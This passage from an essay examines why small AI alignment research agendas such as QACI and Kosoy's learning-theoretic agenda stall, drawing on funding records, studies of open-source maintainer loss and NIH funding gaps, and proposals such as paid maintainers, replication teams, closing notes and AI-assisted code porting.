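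In 2024, Leake's *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* proposed the epistemic state prior as a way around this. The AI would model its user's beliefs instead of searching through programs. The user would make a series of tagged claims, and the AI would infer their other beliefs from them.

The model has to allow for people having inconsistent beliefs. Two true statements in arithmetic are logically equivalent, but a person may be certain that 7 × 8 = 56 and have no idea whether a difficult theorem holds. The proposal therefore treats beliefs about each statement separately and favours consistency without requiring it. It also sets expectations about how much information the user's beliefs contain and how much those beliefs change from one second to the next.

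Leake called much of this "pseudomath", admitted to being bad at mathematics, and said the reason for posting it anyway was that "apparently nobody else will". A reader asked what would happen if the user turned out to be a poor judge of some important subject, and hoped that Scott Garrabrant, Kosoy and others would say whether the idea worked.

### How QACI went quiet

Leake set up an index of the research, Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan*, and promised to keep it up to date. Leake had announced the organisation in *Orthogonal*, expecting significant progress within months to years. Several researchers intended to work full-time, and Leake hoped to run a fellowship if there was enough money.

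*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists only one output from 2024 for QACI, the epistemic state prior. Leake later mentioned some work on a second version, "QACI2", but thought the new prior had superseded it. In the same comment, Leake still cited QACI and the new prior as evidence that people were working on what goals an AI should have. Elsewhere Leake argued that researchers had barely tried to write such goals out in full and could make reasonable progress if they did.

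So Leake did not present QACI as a failure. The 2025 review has no heading for it, and it doesn't seem to be among the inactive agendas in the Graveyard. These omissions are weak evidence that work has stopped, since *Methodology* warns against inferring much from them. By the definitions used for the other cases, QACI is probably orphaned, because nobody has refuted it and the new prior would replace only one part of it.

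QACI would be hard for anyone else to take over. One reader complained that the formal version had a lot of mathematics but little explanation of its aim, and asked what the abbreviation stood for. Another made flashcards to help people learn it, and reported that someone had found them easier to follow than the post. The 2024 review found no published critique of QACI, which may mean only that few people had understood it well enough to write one.

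### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AIs. The theory should define what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person, translate between their ways of describing the world, and produce requirements for training. Much of the work so far has been on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and act when the world is too complicated to model fully.

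An ordinary Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and adjusts these as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but no agent can hold a complete description of a world that contains the agent itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may leave things open. It is a set *C* of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action *a* whose worst expected result is best:

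choose *a* to maximise min<sub>*P*∈*C*</sub> E<sub>*P*</sub>[*U*(*a*)]

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Taking an umbrella is worth 0.7 whatever happens. Leaving it at home is worth 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value could be as low as 0.4, and the agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who had to commit to one figure and chose 25% would expect 0.75 without the umbrella and would leave it at home.

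Leake doubted that this would work for a powerful AI, but acknowledged a possible misunderstanding. Leake's concern was that if there is always some hypothesis under which acting could be disastrous, the agent will do nothing. A reader replied that the uncertainty represents limits on which hypotheses an agent can write down, and that the theory includes an adversary mainly to make the proofs work. Leake answered that an agent that plans for the worst case behaves the same under either interpretation.

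How serious the objection is depends on how vague the hypotheses are, and part of the research is about which hypotheses an agent can learn from. Researchers measure learning by regret, which is how much less the agent achieves than the best policy would have. For instance, if they can prove that total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, the upper limit on average regret per decision is a tenth as large after a million decisions as after 10,000.

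The agenda produced four papers or posts and a set of introductory lectures in 2024. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists six outputs from it, including a paper on regret bounds by Alexander Appel and Kosoy. Brittany Gelb wrote an introduction to infra-Bayesianism and Marcus Ogren extended a related theory of physics, both without Kosoy as a co-author. Kosoy still leads the work, but other people can now explain and extend parts of it.

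Kosoy's team also had support from an existing organisation, the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, before it had its own. ALTER (2025) reported that its work with the team had become a separate organisation with "new and additional support", though ALTER still helps with some of the administration. Orthogonal was a new organisation from the beginning, and its founder also had to lead the research.

### What the announced money shows

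The 2024 review gives these figures for the two agendas and some other small teams. Two of the teams are connected to earlier cases. Cadenza Labs hosts the contrast-consistent search library, and Jessica Rumbelow, who helped discover glitch tokens, is one of the two people named at Leap.

| Work | Estimated staff | Announced funding, 2023–24 | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| QACI | 1–10 | $55,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
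| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | $123,000 | EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA |
| Cadenza Labs | 3 | None | Self-funded and volunteers |
| Leap, an interpretability start-up | 1–10 | $425,000 | EA Funds, Open Philanthropy, investors |
| Causal abstraction | 1–10 | $737,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood Research's AI control work | 9 | $6,398,000 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund |

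If the $123,000 had to support three people for two years, each would have received $20,500 a year. Redwood's figure comes to about $355,000 a year per person, although some of that money probably paid for other staff and computing. The Long-Term Future Fund paid TransformerLens's maintainer $90,000 for one year. Either the theorists worked for very little or the announced figures leave out much of their income.

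The table's entries probably leave out some funding. Leake had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund when Orthogonal started, but QACI's entry names only the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that Kosoy's agenda survived because it had about twice as much money.

The number of funders may matter more than the total amount of funding. In 2025 Kosoy's agenda had four: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), and two British government bodies, the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute. If one declines to renew, the group still has three others to ask. But funders may have joined because the work was already going well, and with only two agendas to compare, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

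### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest example of money disappearing for reasons unrelated to the research. Its main backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed more than $160 million to causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention.

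The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees who were counting on their next payment had almost no warning.

The $160 million covers all the fund's causes and includes money that had already reached grantees, so the loss to AI safety was certainly smaller. An exact figure would require identifying the AI grants and finding out how much of each the fund had paid.

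Grantees who had already been paid were also at some risk, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes recover money that a failed company gave away. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group founded by Paul Christiano, said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023 the people handling the bankruptcy went to court to get records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received $6.5 million, but both organisations kept operating.

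Other funders helped, though they had less money to spare. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how the collapse affected its budget, but invited people who had lost FTX grants to apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publicised its fast-track grants in the following weeks. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest on the future of AI, similar to one the Future Fund had announced. It offered $225,000 in total, while the Future Fund had offered single prizes of up to $1.5 million.

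It is much harder to name a technical alignment project that ended because FTX funding stopped. Redwood Research was losing confidence in interpretability that winter, but its researchers attributed this to their results. The people most exposed were probably those who had been promised a stipend and had not yet started, and a project that never started leaves no repository or paper.

### Living from grant to grant

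The Long-Term Future Fund was for years one of the main sources of money for individual researchers. When a stipend ran out, a researcher generally had to reapply to continue. Good work did not guarantee renewal, because the decision also depended on the fund's income.

If a grant lasts six months and a decision on the next one takes two, a researcher has to apply after four months, with only two-thirds of the work done, to avoid a gap in funding. Anyone who waits for the final result before applying will have to live on savings for two months or take another job.

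Each renewal is also a chance for the work to stop. Two years of work takes three renewals on six-month grants and one on one-year grants. If each renewal has a 70% chance of success, the chance of funding for the full two years is about 34% (0.7³) on six-month grants and 70% on one-year grants. Real funders don't decide at random, and some projects ought to stop after six months, so this calculation shows only how quickly the risk adds up.

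The fund itself ran short of money in 2023. In the second half of the year, its managers appealed for donations, saying they had less than they could usefully spend. Open Philanthropy offered to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit. The collapse of FTX had removed a large funder, so more people were probably turning to those that were left.

The Transformative AI Fund has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which may make little difference to someone seeking a first grant. But a theorist in the third year of an agenda may find it harder to qualify, and is more likely to need a funder that can support an organisation, such as ARIA or Coefficient Giving.

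Public records rarely show what happened to a project after the last payment. A grant database gives the amount, the date and a line about the purpose, but a missing renewal could mean the funder refused, the researcher never applied, or the researcher had found a job. The Shallow Reviews no longer list funding, so they can't supply the missing information.

Funders don't always know what happened to the projects they supported. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander that also runs a small grants programme, asked its first two groups of grantees for progress reports. According to its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, many had not replied, and many said the request had gone to their spam folder. The first project on the list, on antibiotics, had sent a report in 2022 but none for the three-year update, so a reader can't tell whether the project had failed or finished, or whether the grantee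 had missed the email.

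## Do short grants and single-person dependence cause the dead ends?

Grant records don't explain why a renewal is missing, so they can't show whether short grants turn good leads into dead ends. The claim that they do, made worse by dependence on one person, has four steps:

1. One person holds most of the knowledge that the work needs.
2. A short grant pays that person to produce a result but not to look after it.
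3. The grant ends and the person leaves.
4. Nobody else has enough reason to carry on.

Software engineers and economists have measured something close to each step, though not in alignment research. They found that dependence on one person is normal and that funding gaps drive people away. The fourth step varies most from project to project, and it seems to depend more on whether other people need the work than on the length of the grant.

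### How often projects lose their core developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, began with the 500 most-starred GitHub projects in each of six programming languages. They removed projects that had incomplete histories or less than two years of activity, weren't software, or were labelled unmaintained, which left 1,932. For each year of a project's life, they estimated its truck factor, the number of key developers it depended on.

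The projects are among the most popular on GitHub, yet 57% depended on one person (a truck factor of 1) and another 25% depended on two. Dependence on one or two people therefore can't by itself explain why some projects die.

In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers had left at some point. Two-thirds of these projects had a single core developer. Such projects made up a little over half of the sample, so they lost their core team roughly one and a half times as often as the others. Projects with more core developers can also lose all of them. The Point Cloud Library, a large project for processing 3D scans, had six core developers, and all of them had stopped by June 2015. The nonprofit that had supported it stopped updating its website in 2014.

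The 16% is probably too low for small research projects because Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if that person's last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. If a sole developer stops and nobody else ever changes the code, as typically happens with a repository from a single stipend, there is no later change to compare with, so the project doesn't count as abandoned.

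In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including much less popular ones. A project needed only 20 stars, ten contributors and two years of history. About 90% had lost their core team at least once, and only 27% of those had found a new core developer. About 65% of all the projects had therefore lost their core team and never replaced it, compared with about 10% in the earlier sample. Some of the gap probably exists because Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no changes for a year as gone.

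The paper's full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue. Its results don't support that, since the losses were common and most projects didn't recover. Few of the unrecovered projects seem to have been finished software that no longer needed a core team. Avelino and colleagues read the README files of the 187 projects in their sample that hadn't recovered, and found only one described as complete.

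Some of the developers counted as lost had only taken long breaks and later came back. When Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year rule, it wrongly classed 18% of core developers as gone.

### Who takes over, and why

Of the 315 projects that lost their core team in the 2019 study, 128 (41%) recovered. A single new core developer was responsible for 86% of these recoveries, and in 64% the replacement arrived within a year of the loss. The new core developers had all contributed before the loss in 52% of the recoveries and were all newcomers in 41%, while the remaining 7% had some of each. TransformerLens's successors have included a newcomer, Bryce Meyer, and an existing contributor, Jonah Larson.

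Avelino and colleagues emailed the new core developers to ask why they had stepped in, and 33 replied. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. Another 16% mentioned wanting to keep the project alive, and 13% were paid for the work. When asked what had helped, 41% mentioned friendly and active owners.

The most common obstacle was lack of time (26%), followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main repository (19%), sometimes because the owners had disappeared. Just 7% mentioned lack of money. However, the survey reached only people who had succeeded in taking over as core developers, so it missed anyone who wanted to but couldn't afford it.

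These answers suggest that a project's best protection is a user who can program and still needs it. Popularity alone doesn't guarantee such a user. Lucid was also popular, but researchers who had switched to PyTorch had little use for it. Theory agendas like QACI are worse off because nobody uses them as tools for other work, so no user has a practical reason to maintain them.

The evidence is mixed on whether projects become easier to rescue as they age. In the 2019 sample, projects that recovered had a median age of three years when they lost their core team, compared with four for those that didn't. Nourry and colleagues found the opposite, and suggested that older projects have had more time to attract users who would rescue them.

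### Does published research code still run?

If short grants pay for results but not upkeep, research code should work when published and fail later. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested whether such code works at all. Jupyter notebooks are documents that combine code with its output, so a reader can rerun an analysis and compare the results.

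They searched a large archive of biomedical papers for links to notebooks on GitHub and wrote a program to install what each notebook needed and run it. The program tried only Python notebooks whose repositories listed the other software they required. Samuel and Mietchen (2022) had already reported a first run in an earlier version of the paper, and the second run covered a much larger collection:

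| Stage | 2021 run | 2023 run |
|---|---|---|
| Python notebooks found | 8,160 | 22,578 |
| Listed their required software | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Required software installed | 2,684 | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 396 | 1,203 |
| Gave the published results | 245 | 879 |

In 2023, only 8.5% of the notebooks that the program could install and try to run gave the published results. Those notebooks made up under 4% of all the Python notebooks.

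In 6,588 cases, the notebook failed because software was missing or wouldn't load. In another 1,249, it couldn't find a file, often because the researchers had left the data out or had used a file path that existed only on their own computer. A patient reader could fix many of these faults, so the table understates how much of the code could be salvaged.

Many of the faults must have been there from the start. A file that the researchers never uploaded was missing on the day of publication. Errors per notebook were also highest for papers from 2021, only two years before the second run, whereas decay over time should have made the oldest papers worst. (That comparison is rough, because old notebooks may have failed at the installation stage instead.)

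The second step of the claim is therefore too narrow. Researchers often don't make their code usable by others in the first place, and maintenance can't preserve code that never worked on another machine. Short grants are probably not the main reason, because biomedical researchers often have grants lasting several years. Lucid's notebooks, which worked until Colab dropped the old version of TensorFlow, are a better example of code decay.

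### When the money arrives late

It is hard to test whether funding gaps end good projects, because funders tend to stop funding bad ones. Late renewals make this easier to test. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds many biomedical labs through R01 grants, which usually last four or five years. Labs can then apply for renewal, but only about one application in five succeeds. Even a successful renewal sometimes arrives weeks or months after the old grant has run out.

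Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, used payment records from 31 universities to compare labs whose approved renewals came more than 30 days late with labs whose approved renewals came on time. Among the labs with late renewals, those with a single R01 spent 52% less than the comparison group over the 16 months around the gap, and 96% less in the worst month. Their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. Those with several R01s kept their spending steady.

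Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed the people in those labs through US tax records. More than 20% of renewed grants between 2005 and 2018 arrived late. In labs with one R01, a late grant made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. About half of the additional people without US jobs had apparently moved abroad, and most published less afterwards. The effect lasted at least five years.

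Students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, with a rise of 6.1 points. Professors, whose universities paid their salaries, and people in labs with several R01s weren't affected. Delays of over 90 days had no greater effect than shorter ones. One lab leader told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already started another job by the time the money came.

The NIH doesn't delay grants at random, and it may fund the projects it likes best first. Tham and colleagues adjusted for how often each lab had to resubmit its application, a rough sign of what reviewers thought of it, and the results held. Labs with several grants showed no effect, which also suggests that the funding gap itself caused the damage.

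This is good evidence for the third step of the claim. People leave when the money stops, even if the funder wants the work to continue and pays for it soon afterwards. It also supports the idea that Vanessa Kosoy's theory group is safer with four funders than with one. But Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the interrupted labs published less, so it remains unclear how many findings are lost when people leave.

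An R01 is a long grant, so the harm came from gaps between grants rather than from short grants. Short grants still matter because they end more often, which creates more chances for a gap.

### When the person is gone for good

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied an extreme case of losing one person. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and defined 3,076 small subfields from the topics of these scientists' recent papers. They compared these with about 31,000 subfields in which a similar scientist had not died.

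After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than would otherwise have been expected, while other researchers published 8.6% more. These other researchers had been writing about 89% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

Many of the additional papers came from people new to the subfield, who drew on different literature and whose papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a star while the star was alive. The subfield continued after the star died, but the people who had worked on the star's particular approach did less. Alignment research can similarly thrive while some of its older findings are abandoned.

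### Whether larger teams pick up the work

Small teams may not need to finish what they start if larger teams develop it. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to draw on older, less popular ideas and take a field in a new direction, while large teams developed recent, popular ones.

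The usual measure of disruption compares how later papers cite a work and its references:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the work, two cite both, and two cite only its references, then *D* = (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A high score doesn't mean that many people took up the idea, because a work cited by only one later paper gets the highest possible score, *D* = 1, if no later paper cites its references.

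Several summaries of *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology* give more detail on how others take up small teams' work. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), discoveries by small teams often become the popular topics that large teams develop. *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) gives the example of REST, a design for web services that Roy Fielding developed mostly with his adviser, Dick Taylor. Larger groups in universities and companies later refined and standardised it.

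The finding that small teams are more disruptive is now in dispute. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) argues that, for scientific papers, small teams' advantage is largely an artefact of how researchers measured it. The dispute is about how original small teams are, and large teams could still develop small teams' ideas.

Sparse autoencoders, which passed from a small team at Conjecture to much larger companies, fit the optimistic account. But examples like this one and REST are famous because someone took them up. To learn how often good ideas from small teams disappear, researchers would have to find the ones nobody cited and work out which were good.

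### Would longer grants help?

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. The NIH renewed his grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later wrote that his funding would have ended if he had failed to get good data in time. A six-month stipend would probably have run out before he had much to show.

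*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) provides broader evidence than a single success. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appoints biologists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and gives those it drops two more years of funding. The paper compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group.

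The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work. Skill at spotting talent would not obviously explain the additional failures, and Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the HHMI scientists were taking more risks.

Nintil, a blog about how science works, doubts that the comparison was fair. The HHMI scientists already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group before their appointments, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers, so most of the raw difference predated the appointments. The blog also disputes that NIH grants typically last three years, saying that fewer than 10% are that short.

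HHMI scientists also had more freedom and better feedback, and probably more money, so the study can't isolate the effect of longer funding. Per dollar, they published no more papers than the NIH group. The study is reasonable evidence that secure scientists take more risks, but Azoulay and colleagues warned that the results might not apply to less exceptional researchers.

### The case for letting work stop

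Some people would defend the dead ends on the grounds that, if most new ideas fail, a funder should try many cheaply, stop the weak ones early and put the rest of the money into what works. Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that supports this approach for finding breakthroughs.

Suppose a funder can pay for 60 months of work. Each idea has a 10% chance of being good, a six-month trial reveals whether it is, and a good idea takes another 24 months to complete. The funder could support two ideas for 30 months each, with a 19% chance that at least one is good (1 − 0.9²). Or it could try six ideas for six months each and reserve the other 24 months to complete a good one, with a 47% chance of finding one (1 − 0.9⁶). The second plan is more than twice as likely to succeed, but it leaves at least five of the six projects abandoned, and all six if none of the ideas is good.

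Quick abandonment is efficient only if the funder reliably funds the good ideas again. If a good idea gets its 24 months only 40% of the time, because the money has gone or the researcher has left, the chance of success falls to 19%, the same as for the two long grants. The late NIH grants show how easily this follow-up can fail, since researchers may leave before the money arrives.

The calculation also assumes that six months is enough to judge an idea. That was probably true for contrast-consistent search, which outsiders could test within weeks, but it is much less likely to be true for a mathematical theory of agents. Nintil makes a related objection to the 2015 model, which treats the ideas as a fixed list. Researchers propose what they expect funders to pay for. If they expect to lose their funding after six months, they may never propose anything that takes five years, and nobody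 will know which projects the policy prevented.

Many of the alignment cases support people who defend abandoning projects quickly. Redwood Research gave up interpretability because its own tests discouraged it, and other researchers showed that contrast-consistent search didn't do what its inventors had hoped. It isn't obvious that a longer grant would have produced more knowledge in either case. EleutherAI's note explaining that its experiments had mostly failed saved others from repeating them.

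Failure may also cause short funding, rather than the reverse. Funders renew promising work, so some projects may have short funding histories because they were already failing. This is a serious problem for any simple comparison of long and short grants. It doesn't explain Tham's results, because every lab in those studies won its renewal, or what happened after the deaths of leading scientists, 41% of whom died suddenly. No similar study of alignment grants seems to exist, so we can't tell how many unrenewed projects lost their funding for good reason.

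### From popular software and biomedicine to alignment

The software results apply best to shared libraries such as TransformerLens and Lucid, which resemble the popular projects that Avelino and colleagues studied. Most code from a single stipend wouldn't meet even the less strict inclusion criteria that Nourry and colleagues used, since it rarely has ten contributors. Such code has fewer users who might rescue it, so the chance that someone does is presumably below 27%.

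The funding results are harder to apply to alignment research. In 2007, an average R01 paid $225,000 a year before overheads and supported a lab with staff, while a university usually paid the professor's salary. An alignment researcher on a stipend has no university salary or lab to return to, so they are closer to the postdoctoral researchers, who left in the largest numbers. But a theorist can keep working without equipment, and volunteers at Cadenza Labs still maintain the contrast-consistent search library.

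Leaving may also have different consequences in alignment research than in biomedicine. Most people who left the interrupted biomedical labs published less, and those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than their peers. An alignment researcher whose grant ends may be able to get a better-paid job at an AI company and continue similar research there. Chris Olah, for example, continued studying circuits at Anthropic while Lucid went unmaintained.

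The study of scientists' deaths probably applies least well to theory. The typical subfield it examined already had about 60 papers when the leading scientist died, mostly by people who had never worked with that scientist. Kosoy's agenda had six listed outputs in 2025, several by her own collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are exceedingly small.

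## Ways to keep or revive abandoned work

When a project loses its only developer, it usually stays unmaintained until a user needs it enough to take over, and most small alignment projects have few users. Funders and researchers can make the work more likely to survive by paying a maintainer, moving the software to an institution, paying people to replicate others' results, or publishing a closing note when a project stops. AI coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, may make these measures cheaper.

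### Paying a maintainer

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, began paying for the upkeep of scientific software in 2019. According to BSSw's *Essential Open Source Software for Science program*, it did so because grants often run out shortly after researchers release new software, and many projects are short of money a few years later, just as they become widely used.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has made 193 grants worth $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000 each. Its early grants were smaller. In the second round, it gave $3.8 million to 23 projects, or about $165,000 each. A grant of that size would cover nearly two years of the stipend that TransformerLens's maintainer received.

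According to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, all the grants led to technical work, and nearly half the grantees worked with other open-source projects. Maintainers of established projects typically felt able to handle the technical work but wanted help managing the project, finding contributors and planning for its future, which a stipend for one programmer doesn't cover.

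Much of this evidence comes from the grantees, and CZI's summary doesn't include the number of projects that still had a maintainer after their grants ended. CZI also chose software that many biomedical researchers already used, so its results are a poor guide to a tool with 20 users.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds software that much other software depends on. Groh and Krakenbürger report in *The Sovereign Tech Fund* that it invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies in its first two years, very roughly €390,000 each. The Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* draws on interviews with six of the first nine projects. The report was mainly meant to test how the fund chose and commissioned work, and it came too early to show whether the benefits lasted.

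The agency also pays individuals. *Introducing the Fellowship for Maintainers* (Swillus) explains that most maintenance, such as reviewing changes and dealing with security problems, is unpaid and out of sight. The one-year pilot had six maintainers (Swillus, *Meet the Sovereign Tech Fellows*). One of them, a Python developer, reports opening 901 pull requests and closing 446 issues (hugovk, *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*). He has since returned for another year, so his case can't show what happens when the funding ends. Neither funder appears to have published a follow-up of projects whose funding had ended, which is the evidence alignment funders would most need.

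### One maintainer or fifty repairs

If 50 research groups each spend two weeks getting the same old library to work with current models, they use 100 weeks in total, or about two working years of 48 weeks. At $90,000 a year, the rate of the TransformerLens stipend, that time costs $187,500, about twice the cost of a maintainer for a year. Each repair costs $3,750, so the maintainer is worth paying if at least 24 groups would otherwise do the repair themselves.

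The result depends heavily on how much of each group's time the maintainer saves:

| Assumption | Time saved across 50 groups | Groups needed to cover $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer saves each group two weeks | $187,500 | 24 |
| Maintainer saves one week, because every group has special needs | $93,750 | 48 |
| Repairs take only two days with AI agents, and the maintainer saves both | $37,500 | 120 |

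The comparison leaves out the research lost when groups give up on broken code. It also ignores the mistakes that separate repairs can cause. Fifty repairs can produce fifty slightly different versions, and a bug fixed in one remains in the others. Both omissions understate the maintainer's value.

Other omissions make the maintainer look too valuable. The library will need work again next year, while some of the groups will need it only once. Somebody has to find a suitable maintainer, and a group that repairs code itself learns how it works. However, maintainers can use AI agents too, so one person might look after several libraries. The biggest problem is that the example assumes 50 groups want the same code, when most code from a single stipend has far fewer users.

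### Giving software to an institution

An institution can hold a project's money, permissions and legal responsibility as developers come and go. NumFOCUS, an American nonprofit, does this for many scientific software projects. NumFOCUS reported that six of the 32 successful proposals in an early CZI round came from projects it sponsored, including NumPy and pandas. Having an organisation that can receive a grant must help, but these are among the most widely used packages in science and might well have won anyway.

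Robert Haase of the Technical University of Dresden credits funding from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) with turning his software into a community project that "doesn't rely anymore on single individuals or groups". The quote appears in *How open source software is transforming biomedicine* on CZI's website, so it is a grantee's praise published by his funder. Still, the outcome he describes, a higher truck factor, is the right one.

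Moving a repository to an organisation's account takes little effort and makes it easier for a successor to get permission to change the code. But the organisation must also provide people who have time to maintain it. Lucid was in Google's TensorFlow account and still went unmaintained. nnsight is more likely to be maintained because its university host has a grant and staff to run it.

### Paying people to repeat results

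A replication can show whether an abandoned finding is worth more work, but success is far from certain even with ordinary machine-learning papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites a 2019 effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code.

Alignment researchers have discussed setting up a permanent replication team of early-career researchers, at about $200,000 a year. The proposal assumed that a junior researcher could judge how solid a paper was in 10 to 25 hours, but another group that had tried to build on one well-known safety paper said it had taken them far longer. The budget depends heavily on this estimate, since one person working 1,800 hours a year could check 72 papers at 25 hours each but only seven at 250. Funding may not be the obstacle, because somebody involved in running the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected such a team to raise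 money easily.

A replication can fail even when the original finding is correct. The paper may omit details that the result depends on, and a newcomer can easily introduce a bug. A replication team would therefore have to contact the original researchers, which takes more time. In a recent challenge at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, AI agents repeated published work. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of this challenge, Open Reproductions, rechecked every claim to have disproved a result.

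### Publishing a closing note

A closing note is a short document published when a project stops, with the code, the data and the reasons for stopping. EleutherAI's note on its largely unsuccessful experiments is a good example. Writing one might take a few days, and the best person to do it is usually still available.

RECLAIM gives some idea of what releasing the materials is worth. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS, another major conference, in 2025. They grouped the papers by what the researchers had released, and separately estimated how common each kind of release was:

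| Released | Share of 687 papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| Data only | 13% | 15% |

Each agent tried each paper once, and each group had only 33 or 34 papers. The agents also weren't the strongest available. Researchers who release everything may do more careful work, so the release may not explain the whole difference.

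The failures suggest what a useful note should contain. Only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough detail for Salunkhe and colleagues to determine how much computing the experiment needed. The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A note that gives the hardware, the running time and a few intermediate results would help with both problems. It should also state whether someone else may take over the repository.

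Funders could require such a note before paying the last instalment of a stipend. Information is much harder to get later, as Astral Codex Ten found when grantees did not answer its emails.

### Porting old code with AI agents

The most impressive recent repair job was on Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. This took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and describes the process:

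1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new one.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. For each piece of work, two further copies of Claude looked for faults. They saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it.
4. Claude fixed errors until the program compiled, and then until it passed all of Bun's tests on every type of computer it supports.

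Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, several copies of Claude were undoing one another's changes.

Computing for the port cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. At the same rate, a 5,000-line research repository would cost about $1,500 to port. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that wasn't yet on sale. His claim that Anthropic already ships the new version to customers has some outside support, because Willison (2026) found in his own copy of Claude Code a version of Bun newer than the latest public release.

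Research code would be harder to port safely than Bun, because most code from a short project has few tests or none. Bun had tests with over a million checks that worked with either version. Even with those tests, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Some came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

The port also copied at least one old error from the Zig code. This is a serious limitation for research, because a faithful port reproduces the original's mistakes. If an agent had ported the first code for contrast-consistent search, it would probably have kept the major bugs that Fabien Roger found. Agents make it easier to get old code running, but a person still has to check whether the code was right.

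### The shortage of reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, about 90% of them written by AI tools.

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, as automated review took over much of the work. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, though He and colleagues couldn't measure whether the code had become harder to maintain.

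A company can assign more engineers to review code, but a library like TransformerLens depends on one person for most of its reviews.

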